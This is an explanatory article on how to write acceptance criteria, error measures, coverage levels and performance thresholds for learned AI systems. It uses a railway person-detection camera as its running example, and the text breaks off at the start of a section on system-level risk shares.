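# Writing acceptance criteria and test coverage levels for AI systems that cannot be fully specified

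## What acceptance criteria and coverage levels are, and why learned systems make them hard to write

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a system must meet before a customer, a regulator or another responsible party accepts it. A coverage level states how much of what could be tested must be tested. Software engineers normally base both on a detailed description of what the program should do. Machine learning systems, whose behaviour an algorithm derives from example data, lack most of that description. A railway may order a camera that "detects people reliably", and a bank an assistant that "gives helpful answers", but nobody can list every possible input with its correct output. The buyer must still decide whether to accept the system.

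### The terms, in ordinary software

A requirement states something that a system must be able to do. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *General concepts*, the first part of the 29119 series of international standards on software testing, gives the example that a system must store each registered user's date of birth. A specification supplies the detail. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses an older engineering definition, under which a specification sets out requirements, design or behaviour "in a complete, precise, verifiable manner". For the date of birth, it would set the format and require the form to reject 30 February and any future date.

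A tester who types in 30 February therefore knows what should happen. The specification serves as the test oracle, the source a tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) also allow a similar program or a human expert's opinion to serve as the oracle. For dates, a calendar would work too.

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terms* (Wiegers and Beatty, 2013) defines acceptance criteria as the conditions a product must satisfy for a user, customer or other stakeholder to accept it. The parties should set these conditions before testing, since otherwise the results can influence them. For example, a shop might require that the registration form save each record within two seconds. The measure is the time taken to save a record, and the threshold is two seconds, the longest time that meets the criterion.

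ISO/IEC/IEEE's standard describes exhaustive testing as impossible in nearly all non-trivial cases, so testers must choose what to test. A coverage item is one thing that tests can exercise, such as a line of code or a setting with a particular value ("browser = Firefox"). The coverage level is the share of those items that the tests must exercise, and how often they must exercise each. A coverage percentage means little unless the test plan says which items it counts. Suppose a web form has to work in three browsers and four languages. If testers run one test per language and use each browser at least once, the four tests exercise all seven single values, which is 100% coverage. The same tests exercise only four of the twelve combinations of browser and language, which is 33% coverage.

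Besides expecting the form to store dates correctly, customers expect that only authorised staff can read the entry and that somebody can correct a mistake. Trustworthiness is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified. For example, a log of every access to the record lets an auditor check who has read it. For AI systems, these expectations usually include robustness (steady performance under difficult conditions), fairness, transparency and human control.

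### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

The running example is a train-mounted camera system that must detect people on the track in time for the train to brake. Its numbers are illustrative.

The developers of this camera system collect images, label the ones that show people, and let a learning algorithm build a model from them. No engineer writes down the rule by which the system recognises a person. Jöckel and colleagues point out that the data define the expected behaviour only for the images they contain, and that nobody can fully assure it for any other image. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a learned specification, which means that a system can misbehave even though its code is correct. If the training images show nobody crouching, the developers have in effect left crouching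 people out of the specification, and a code review will not reveal the omission.

This also breaks the usual traceability from requirement to program. In conventional software, an auditor can trace "refuse 30 February" to the lines of code that do it. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a course outline from an international body that certifies software testers, notes that many AI projects begin with vague goals and let the training data supply the rest, which can make traceability inadequate for safety work.

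One response is to write requirements for the data as well. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, says that data requirements can specify sources, freshness and quality thresholds, among other things, and that testers can check each of these. For products built on language models, it treats the test questions, scoring rules and thresholds as the specification itself. This gives everyone a definite text to work from, but the specification then leaves out any situation the test questions don't cover. The same paper cites research by Habibullah and colleagues, who found that qualities such as fairness lack agreed definitions and scales of measurement, a problem that better data requirements would not solve.

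Developers of a learned system must also expect errors. Jöckel and colleagues argue that a correctness requirement has to be probabilistic, such as a component detecting stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. If a registration form accepts 30 February, a programmer can find the fault, repair it and run the test again. Jöckel and colleagues see no equivalent of such a fault in a trained model. When the model misses a person in a test image, there is no line of code to correct. If the system falls short of its target, the developers have to build a new model and test it on new images, because what they learned from the old ones could influence the new model and inflate its result. Test reports on learned components therefore tend to give one overall figure and leave out the individual failures. This seems a real loss for a safety system, since a list of the missed people might show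 that most of them were crouching. Jöckel and colleagues assign the search for such weak points to a separate analysis phase before the test.

### Counting the errors

If some errors are inevitable, a criterion has to state which errors it limits and how it counts them. The usual tool is the confusion matrix, a table that sets the system's outputs against the truth. Suppose the railway tests its camera system on 10,000 images, of which 500 show a person on the track:

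| | Person on the track | Nobody on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports a person** | 480 true positives | 95 false positives |
| **System reports nobody** | 20 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

Three measures come from this table:

- Recall is the share of actual people that the system finds: 480 / (480 + 20) = 96%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 480 / (480 + 95) = 83%.
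- The false-positive rate is the share of empty scenes that set off an alarm: 95 / (95 + 9,405) = 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the system judges correctly, is almost 99%, but it is a poor guide here because a system that never reported anybody would be right on the 9,500 empty images and reach 95%. On this test set, that system would meet the "accuracy of 95%" that ISTQB gives as an example of an acceptance criterion for an image recognition system. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, does not distinguish missed people from false alarms. It is 89% for the table above, and it would also be 89% for a system with the same 480 detections, 95 missed people and 20 false alarms, although a railway would be unlikely to consider the two systems equal.

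Precision also depends on how often people appear in the test images, whereas recall and the false-positive rate do not, provided that the images are equally difficult. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a person in service. At the recall and false-positive rate in the table, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and about one correct alarm per 10,000 images, so its precision would be roughly 1%. On a test set in which half the images show people, the same system would have a precision of 99%. A supplier could truthfully report either figure, which is a good reason to specify the mix of images in any precision criterion.

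An acceptance criterion that uses the term "false positive" should state which event counts as positive, because the meaning varies. In the railway example, a false positive is a needless alarm, but in ISO/IEC's 2020 guidelines it is a reported pass that should have been a failure.

### Outputs that vary and answers that people dispute

All of these counts depend on the system always giving the same output for an image and on somebody knowing the correct output. The first condition often holds for a model that its developers freeze before delivery. ISTQB calls such systems "locked" and considers them mostly deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output, although large networks can still vary with hardware and numerical rounding. Other systems include randomness by design, and some keep learning in service. A single pass proves little for these systems because the next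 run may fail, so a criterion has to set how many times testers repeat each input and how many of the repeats must succeed.

The second assumption leads to what testers call the test oracle problem, the difficulty of determining whether a test has passed or failed. ISO/IEC's guidelines describe it as the main challenge in testing AI. It arises even for the camera, because two people labelling images may disagree about whether a dark shape behind a signal post is a person, or whether someone standing beside the rail is on the track. Jöckel and colleagues note that people do most labelling by hand, sometimes ambiguously, and that some labels depend on long observation, such as whether a cancer therapy worked. ISTQB adds that users of a virtual assistant may differ widely over what a correct answer is.

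Disputed labels directly affect the measures. Suppose the system found a person in 480 of the 500 "person" images, a recall of 96%, but 10 of the 20 images it counted as misses in fact show a signal post. The system then found 480 of 490 people, and its recall is 98%. If the threshold was 97%, the labelling errors alone would make a passing system fail.

Testers have substitutes for a known right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research that uses language models to judge software tests, counts several mechanisms as oracles, including expected outputs, general properties, comparison between systems, human judgement and metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation states how the output should respond to a change in the input. If a tester slightly darkens an image of a person, for example, the system should still report the person. Nobody has to label the new image, but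 the check is weaker than one against a known answer, because a system that misses the person in both versions passes. Comparison between systems has a similar weakness, since two systems that make the same mistake will agree with each other. ISTQB raises the same concern about using one AI system to grade another.

Coverage levels are hard to define for a related reason. In ordinary testing, a tester groups inputs that the program should treat alike and tries one or a few from each group. With a learned system, a small change in the input can change the output greatly, so success on one night-time image is weak evidence about the next. Some researchers measure coverage by counting activated neurons inside the network. Jöckel and colleagues suggest using factors that degrade the input, such as rain or a dirty lens, and combinations of these factors as coverage items. They also observe that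 practitioners often skip this step and stop when they have run the whole test set. If that set contains no snow, the results will not show that snow was untested.

### How standards have taken up the problem

ISO/IEC published the 2020 guidelines, TR 29119-11, in November of that year. They are a technical report, which describes the state of the art. Their scope includes systems that "can be poorly specified" and an explanation of why acceptance criteria for them are hard to specify. The report covers the characteristics of AI systems, testing across the life cycle, black-box techniques (which look only at inputs and outputs), coverage measures for neural networks, and test environments. The clause on acceptance criteria is short. It starts on page 29, and the next clause starts on page 30. ISO has had the report under periodic review since October 2025.

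The successor on the general question of how to test AI is ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, November 2025). Its 34 pages contain requirements as well as guidance, and they apply the general 29119 testing standards to AI through a risk-based approach. Testers identify what could go wrong with the system, its development or its maintenance, and choose their tests accordingly. The contents list of the final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2025, includes risk identification, test levels and types (with special tests for data quality and for models), coverage measures and an example risk assessment, but no clause headed "acceptance criteria". Working from risk should help a railway decide where to test hardest, but it does not by itself determine what recall the railway should require.

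ISTQB's syllabus of April 2026 comes closer to usable wording. It advises that criteria for AI often need to be statistical, probabilistic or based on thresholds, and it includes a table of examples of uneven quality. One requires that a supervisor can take control of a drone within half a second of its distress signal, which a tester could check much as in ordinary software. Another requires 90% recall from a system that predicts defects, but doesn't specify the conditions of use or the amount of testing. Jöckel and colleagues' criterion is more complete because it requires 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%.

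The difficulty is severe in security certification. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which accredited laboratories test IT products against written security requirements, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. In *SoK*, a study of how these evaluations fail, Patel (2026) explains that the scheme is precise because it relies on lists. If a vendor claims that a device supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. This approach has gaps even for ordinary products, because the prescribed tests check each requirement separately and miss interactions between them. A learned component has no such list. Its behaviour is a learned function, its version changes whenever its weights (the numbers set in training) change, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them. Patel concludes that it is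 not clear what a security requirement for a classifier should state, or what a prescribed test of one would look like.

One experienced evaluator has stated this as an open problem, and it is not an experimental result. Patel argues from the public record and the structure of the scheme, and the evaluations behind the study concerned network and server products. The conclusion probably applies less strongly to the railway. An average over typical inputs is of little use to a security evaluator because an attacker picks out the inputs on which a system fails. On the railway, the images vary with weather and passers-by, and no one is selecting them to make the camera system fail, so a required detection rate over realistic images is meaningful.

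## Turning a vague requirement into statements that can be tested

"Detect people on the track reliably" gives a tester nothing to measure. The sentence leaves open how far ahead the camera system must see, in what weather, how often it may fail, and whether a worker standing beside the rail counts as on the track. The railway can get from there to an acceptance criterion in five steps:

1. Name the task, and who suffers from each kind of error.
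2. Describe the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work.
3. List whatever the parties can state exactly.
4. Choose measures for the rest.
5. Write the criterion.

Exact statements come before measures because each exact statement leaves less for the measures to cover. Few teams finish the list in one pass, because people often discover what they want only when they see what a system does.

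### The task, the errors and the operating domain

The railway needs to detect people early enough to stop the train before it reaches them. If the train needs 400 metres to stop, a correct detection at 100 metres comes too late. A missed person may die, while the braking from a needless alarm can throw standing passengers off their feet and delay the trains behind. After enough needless alarms, a driver may start to ignore the system. These errors harm different people in different ways, so the railway needs a separate limit for each type of error.

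*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) derives data requirements from the operating domain, since the domain determines which conditions developers' images must include. For the camera system, the domain might cover open line at up to 80 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather, rain and light snow, with at least 600 metres of visibility, and people who stand, walk, crouch or lie down. It might exclude tunnels and stations.

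In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), engineers of driving systems pointed out that a system must also recognise when it is leaving its operating domain. If fog cuts visibility to 300 metres, the driver needs a warning, and that warning should have its own acceptance criterion.

### What the parties can state exactly

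A partial requirement states something that must hold for every output, or for every pair of outputs, without giving the right answer in each case. The simplest kind is a fixed limit on outputs. Mattioli and colleagues recommend that a model's requirements define properties of its outputs, such as their boundaries. For the camera system, every reported position must lie inside the image, each result must arrive within a tenth of a second, and a black or frozen picture must produce a fault message and never the answer "nobody". A tester can check these limits as in ordinary software, and a single violation is a failure, but the checks don't help establish whether the system finds people.

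An exact limit can still be the wrong one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched software developers set up automatic checks for a language model that picks out names from tweets. They all wanted outputs without hashtags, and the tool gave them code that looked for the "#" character. That check suited a participant who wanted "#Nike" to appear as "Nike", but not one who wanted the model to skip "#Nike" altogether. Grading more outputs did not help, because every version of the check the tool produced had the same fault. A few agreed examples beside each limit would probably catch most such misunderstandings.

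Metamorphic relations, such as the earlier check with a slightly darkened image, are another kind of partial requirement. Some specify what must stay the same. For example, if a tester mirrors an image, the system should report the same person in the mirrored position. Others specify what must change. If the tester edits the image so that the person stands on a footpath ten metres from the rails, the alarm should stop. A set of relations needs both kinds, because a system that always raises the alarm would satisfy every relation that requires the alarm to persist.

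The difficulty with "must stay the same" is deciding how much the input may change. It would be unreasonable to fail a system for missing a person in a photograph that has been darkened until nobody can see them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human judgement, the third kind of partial requirement. If a change to an image does not affect what people see in it, it should not affect the system's output either.

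They turned this into numbers in four steps:

- They chose the changes with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of 50 available image transformations, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and they ran the experiment on eight, including frost, blur, brightness and noise.
- They measured the size of each change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. The scale is one minus an established score of how much visual information survives the change.
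- They showed original and changed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Five people judged every image, which produced 80,000 answers.
- For each transformation, they estimated the size of change at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, human accuracy held up to 0.84.

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the system be at least as accurate on images changed within the human limit as it is on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that its answers on changed images match its answers on the originals as often as they do when the change is minimal. Because the second requirement needs no correct labels, it is a metamorphic relation with a limit taken from people. It also detects inconsistency that accuracy misses. On compressed images, one model ranked second of seven for preserving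 accuracy but last for preserving its answers.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%, although one model lost eight percentage points on a set of low-resolution images when the contrast changed. The requirement allows no drop at all, and the tester must show this from a sample. Even a system with no real drop would usually fail, because sampling error keeps the upper limit of the estimated drop above zero. A usable criterion therefore needs a tolerance, such as allowing recall to fall by at most one percentage point.

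Correctness-preservation also only compares performance on changed images with performance on the originals, so a poor classifier can satisfy it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier that gets a third of the original images right and a third of the changed ones meets the requirement. The railway would therefore have to add a direct limit on missed people. It would also have to run its own experiment, since the human limits apply to one task and one type of image (for frost, the limit was 0.84 on one image collection and 0.61 on the low-resolution one). The method also yields no requirement for conditions in which people fail. If nobody can make out a figure in dark clothes at night, the system doesn't have to detect it, even if it uses an infrared camera that could.

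### Measures for the rest

Testing whether the system finds people still means counting its errors. Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that these counts can serve as a specification. Nobody can write a rule that identifies all and only the images containing a stop sign, so Berry proposes a plain description of the task ("Return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would"), along with measures, acceptable values for them, and the facts about the context that people need to judge those values.

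A requirement that gives only recall and precision values is incomplete, because the same values can be acceptable in one context and dangerous in another. For example, one system collects pictures of stop signs for training data, and another detects stop signs for a self-driving car. If the collecting system searches 1,000 images, of which 200 show a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 are right, its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. Berry considers this quite good, because people can weed out the mistakes and have only 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In the car, nobody would have time to check, and more than half of the stops would be needless and risk rear-end collisions.

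One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said that customers do not understand the performance measures. A railway manager, for example, may have a firm view on needless emergency stops but none on a precision of 47.5%. The same data scientist preferred to report lift, which is how many times better a model does than random choice. If 15% of a population belongs to the group a company wants to reach, a model with 60% precision has a lift of 4.

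Berry's account leaves several things open, however:

- **The conditions.** A recall of 99% overall is compatible with missing most of the people who appear at night. Berry lists the role of representative training data as a question for future work.
- **Which errors occur.** Berry suggests requiring at least the recall and precision that people achieve, and says that a car which does so will have no more accidents than a human driver. That does not follow. A driver may overlook a half-hidden sign, while a system with the same recall may overlook a large one at a busy junction.
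- **The unit.** Berry counts images, but a car approaches one sign through a long series of them.
- **The amount of evidence.** A system that finds 190 of 200 signs could easily find 186 or 194 of the next 200.
- **The verdict in a close case.** Berry asks what to do when one measure just misses its threshold and the others beat theirs, and leaves the answer to engineering judgement. This may work inside one company. Between a buyer and a supplier it invites a dispute.

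Berry also criticises a rival proposal by Rahimi and colleagues, who would specify that a detector must recognise pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair. Berry doubts that this is any more testable than a requirement to locate a pedestrian to within half a metre. The list has no pass mark, but it requires testers to include wheelchair users, which a recall figure alone would not. A good criterion has both a list of cases and a pass mark.

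There is little other work on this. Another paper called *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 163 publications. It placed only nine, including Berry's, under the elicitation and specification of requirements, and 38 under quality, security, ethics and assessment.

### What practitioners report

The five steps assume that people can say in advance what they want. Habibullah and colleagues asked 19 people at five companies about this, in seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. All worked on systems that let cars perceive their surroundings. One said that the classical approach of writing requirements and breaking them down would be impossible for an autonomous vehicle, so the team would start with a rough set and "learn through testing" how the vehicle should behave. Many relied on operating domains (63% of participants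 discussed them) and on scenarios, meaning particular routes and conditions (58%).

Participants also raised questions they could not settle. One asked whether 100% recall with 50% precision would be good enough. Another wondered how to tell whether a dataset contained enough children and enough variety among them. Precise wording did not always help, because some clients sent clear accuracy requirements with data that made them impossible to meet. The railway could guard against this by checking early whether people can find a crouching person at 600 metres in the camera's images.

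More recent interviews suggest that the difficulty continues after the first version. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They report that developers retrain models and replace sensors faster than anyone updates the documents, so acceptance criteria go out of date. New abilities may also lack criteria. When a system that used to detect pedestrians begins to predict where they will walk, people expect a certain accuracy and speed from the predictions, but they may never turn these expectations into criteria or tests. The interviewers asked specifically about changing requirements, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. Both this sample and that of Habibullah and colleagues come largely from the Swedish car industry.

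*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows 15 months of work on a system that sorts citizens' proposals to the Brazilian government by theme. The study used 43 project documents and six interviews to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria, only 40% of which the team had formally recorded. Nobody had specified the themes. The developers first let an algorithm group the proposals, then compared the results with an official government vocabulary, which gradually became the standard for judging them. No requirements document recorded the change. Acceptance depended on technical measures, the judgement of subject experts and political considerations, with no shared threshold and no check of whether the system was useful in practice. The first author worked on the team and so had unusual access, but was also analysing decisions they had taken part in.

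One remedy is to plan for several rounds of writing and revising the criteria. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a cybersecurity project that used "Layers of Done", stages of a model's development that each have their own measures and acceptance criteria. Participants liked the approach but still found it hard to turn concerns about the model into requirements. For the railway, this would mean treating the first criterion as a draft and setting aside time to revise it before the acceptance test.

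### When people change the criteria after seeing outputs

One danger of revising criteria is that they may come to fit the system. Shankar and colleagues call the underlying pattern criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Education researchers had already seen something similar in teachers, who often update their marking schemes as they grade more assignments. Shankar and colleagues asked nine developers who use language models at work to grade outputs as good or bad while a tool generated automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that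 most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant distorted the grading in a different way, by giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

A railway should welcome a new criterion added after an unexpected failure, because the failure has revealed something the requirement missed. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The original wording may have been stricter than anybody needed, but a supplier could also relax it just to match the system's current performance. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never be final, because they depend on the outputs people have seen, but their study cannot establish this because its sessions lasted only about an hour and used a task that the researchers supplied.

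Later studies have found changing judgements in other settings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a chatbot's answers, then rated them again an average of 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe, which suggests that certain criteria need a period of trial use. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. To separate better ideas from changed standards, the researchers measured how the rating of a control idea moved between the waves and corrected for it. A railway could do something similar by having its labellers rejudge a fixed set of video clips at intervals.

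Criteria also multiply when software writes them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that a process of comparing outputs during training added criteria about evidence, practicality and attempts to game the grading, none of which had been prominent in the human-written originals. (Such grading rubrics belong mainly to language models, which have a section of their own.)

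It is better to let the wording of the criteria change while the team studies development images than to freeze it on the first day, because the team can then use what it learns from the outputs. The team freezes the wording before anyone runs the acceptance test. For each change, it records a version number, the old and new wording, the output that prompted the change and the reason for it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends versioning test sets, scoring rules and thresholds, so that every result is tied to a known version of each.

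The reason for a change should come from the task or the harm, never from what the system can do. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a useful rule for a language model that revises grading criteria: use the response "to identify unclear wording, not to redefine the target". If the outputs show that labellers disagree about workers beside the rail, the railway may define "on the track" as within 1.5 metres of a rail, because a train could strike someone there. If the outputs show that the system misses people who are lying down, changing "people" to "upright people" would redefine the target. The railway can still exclude them, but it should record this as a smaller operating domain and find another way to protect them.

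Changing a criterion also means that old scores can't be compared with new ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) gave the same judge model (an AI model that grades outputs) a stricter scoring instruction, and scores fell on four of five qualities in one dataset and on all four in another. A team that changes a criterion therefore has to grade the same outputs under the old and new versions. According to the review instructions in *RubricArmor* (2026), a changed verdict alone does not prove that a revision works. The reviewer must also check that the new failure comes from the defect in question and that the revision does not exclude valid answers.

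Revised criteria also need to be tested on new outputs. *Evalet* (2025) asked users to repair faulty grading criteria, then tested the repairs on separately generated outputs with the same faults. If the railway revises a criterion after the acceptance test has begun, it likewise needs new test data, and the report should say so. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for judge models, covers whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning and why the team stopped.

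### The parts of a complete criterion

A complete criterion has seven parts. For the camera system they might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of encounters in which the system raises the alarm while the train can still stop |
| Unit counted | One encounter: a person or group on the track, from first coming into view until they leave or the train passes |
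| Operating domain | Open line, up to 80 km/h, day and night, dry weather, rain or light snow, at least 600 m visibility; people standing, walking, crouching or lying |
| Threshold | At least 99% |
| Confidence | The test results must support the threshold with 95% confidence |
| Coverage | At least 20 encounters for every combination of light, weather and posture |
| Consequence of failing | The system does not enter service; a corrected version faces new encounters |

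The railway still has to derive the 99% from the risk it can accept and decide how finely to divide the operating domain. It handles Berry's close case in the last row, where a narrow failure counts as a failure.

The unit used to measure recall makes a large difference. At 80 km/h, a train takes nine seconds to cover the 200 metres between first seeing a person at 600 metres and the last point at which it can brake in time. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 90 frames in that time, or 1,800 over 20 encounters. Suppose one system misses every twentieth frame but always finds the person in the next one, while another misses all 90 frames of a single encounter and no others. Both have 95% recall by frame, but the first could stop the train in all 20 encounters, while the train using the second would hit a person in one of them.

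Per-frame rates also make false alarms seem rare. At ten frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% could mean a needless alarm every ten seconds. The companion criterion should instead limit events that passengers would notice, for example to no more than one needless emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres. It needs the same seven parts. The fixed limits and metamorphic relations are separate tests alongside these two criteria.

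The railway has to define what counts as an encounter before the test. Otherwise the supplier can argue after every miss that the person appeared too late. A group counts once in the table because one alarm stops the train for all of them. No alarm can stop a train at full speed in time for someone who steps onto the track 200 metres ahead. The railway might leave such cases out of the 99% and instead require the system to react within half a second, since even partial braking makes a collision less severe.

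## Choosing the performance threshold

The railway's criterion requires a timely alarm in at least 99% of encounters. A threshold like this can be based on how well people do the task now, how well an existing system does it, how much risk the railway tolerates overall, or how much worse a missed person is than a needless emergency stop. These four approaches can produce very different thresholds for the same camera.

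### The performance of people who do the task now

On European railways, comparing a system with people has a legal basis. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU Regulation 402/2013 allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. An applicant can follow a code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe enough in use. They argue that a human driver can serve as the comparison for a system with ordinary colour cameras, because experts consider such cameras similar to the eye.

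This means the railway doesn't have to say how many accidents are acceptable, since society already tolerates the drivers' record. But that record is poorly known. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, people noticed a person on the track at a median distance of 240 metres by day, 400 metres by day if the person wore a safety jacket, and under 60 metres at night with or without the jacket. The train in the running example needs 400 metres to stop, so even in daylight its driver would typically see a pedestrian without a safety jacket too late to stop.

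*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% in all conditions. Because data on avoided collisions are hard to get, the paper infers how often obstacles occur from accidents at night and in curves, where drivers cannot see an obstacle in time. The estimate is sound only if obstacles are about as common there as elsewhere. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 40% for the 28% figure.

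Tagiew and Balaji add 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which appeared about 800 metres ahead. The published data include reaction times and distances but not the number of cubes missed, so they could support a limit on reaction time but not on recall. A cube appeared every few minutes, which probably kept the drivers more alert than a normal shift would.

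The railway cannot use any of these figures directly in the criterion. The accident records, for instance, may include people who appeared too late for any train to stop, and the railway might exclude those cases from its 99% threshold. The railway would have to test drivers and the camera on the same encounters.

The railway would also have to decide which drivers to compare the camera with. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model should match the average person or the best one. Suppose that in the railway's trials, drivers on average detect 80% of people in time, attentive drivers 88%, and the best tenth 94%. A camera that detects 90% would pass if compared with average or attentive drivers, but fail if compared with the best tenth.

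Road regulators have debated for years how safe automated vehicles must be. Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation, lists three standards that the UK's Law Commissions put forward: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The government proposes the first, which it considers stricter than the average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The average may already be easy to beat. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless cars in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. According to UN News (2026), international rules similarly require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

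Agreeing on a "careful and competent" driver as the standard still leaves the numerical threshold undecided. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations, and warns that an overly careful reference driver would hold up traffic. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested two mathematical models that a UN regulation offers as competent and careful drivers. They used 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car cut in and the real driver braked in time. One model brakes only when a collision is less than two seconds away, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the real drivers did. A manufacturer would therefore face an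 easier test against the late-braking model, although both models carry the same description. The sample contains no crashes and no distracted drivers, so it cannot show how either model compares with the average driver.

Some critics reject the human baseline. The Department for Transport reports that respondents to an earlier call for evidence commonly complained that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, risks setting an unambitious or poorly defined standard. Several argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles, as it does of rail and aviation. The complaint seems even stronger for the railway, where a driver who sees a person often cannot stop in time. On this evidence, the human baseline is better as a minimum than as the threshold.

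### The performance of the system being replaced

If the line already has an older detection system, the railway can run both systems on the same encounters and compare the results. The criterion needs a tolerance, as it did for the altered images earlier. Medical researchers call theirs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance they would accept, usually in return for some other benefit.

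EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the trial plan. After the trial, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true difference between the two treatments, and the whole interval must lie on the acceptable side of the margin. Suppose the old system has a recall of 97%, and the railway would accept a loss of up to one percentage point because the new system causes far fewer needless stops. Three possible results show how the rule works:

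| Estimated change in recall | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 points | −0.6 to +1.0 | Pass |
| +0.2 points | −1.5 to +1.9 | Fail, since the true loss could be 1.5 points |
| −0.3 points | −0.8 to +0.2 | Pass, although the new system is probably slightly worse |

A system can fail, in other words, because the test was too small, and a slightly inferior system can pass.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The non-inferiority margin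 was 20%, so the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. The estimate favored AI-supported screening, but the result doesn't rule out 18% more interval cancers. The hospitals saved 44% of the reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The same review describes another trial in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading and still counted as non-inferior.

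Almost any system would pass if the margin were wide enough. EMA wants the margin justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no rule covers every situation. It helps to express the margin as harm. In the Swedish trial, 20% of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women is about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women, which a patient or doctor can weigh against shorter waiting times more easily than a percentage.

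Small losses within the margin can also add up. If the railway compares each update only with the previous version, five updates that each lose 0.8 points would all be within a one-point margin, but recall would fall from 97% to 93%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem, known as bio-creep, and reports that it occurred regularly in simulations of approval policies without error-rate guarantees. One safeguard is to compare every update with the original system.

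A single overall comparison may also hide a lack of progress on the hardest cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there was no gain. The railway could apply its margin separately to difficult encounters, such as people lying down at night.

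The existing system is a convenient baseline because its owner can usually measure its performance, but that performance is a poor guide to what is safe. If an old camera missed one person in ten and nobody noticed, a replacement could miss about as many and still count as non-inferior.

### A share of the risk tolerated for the whole system

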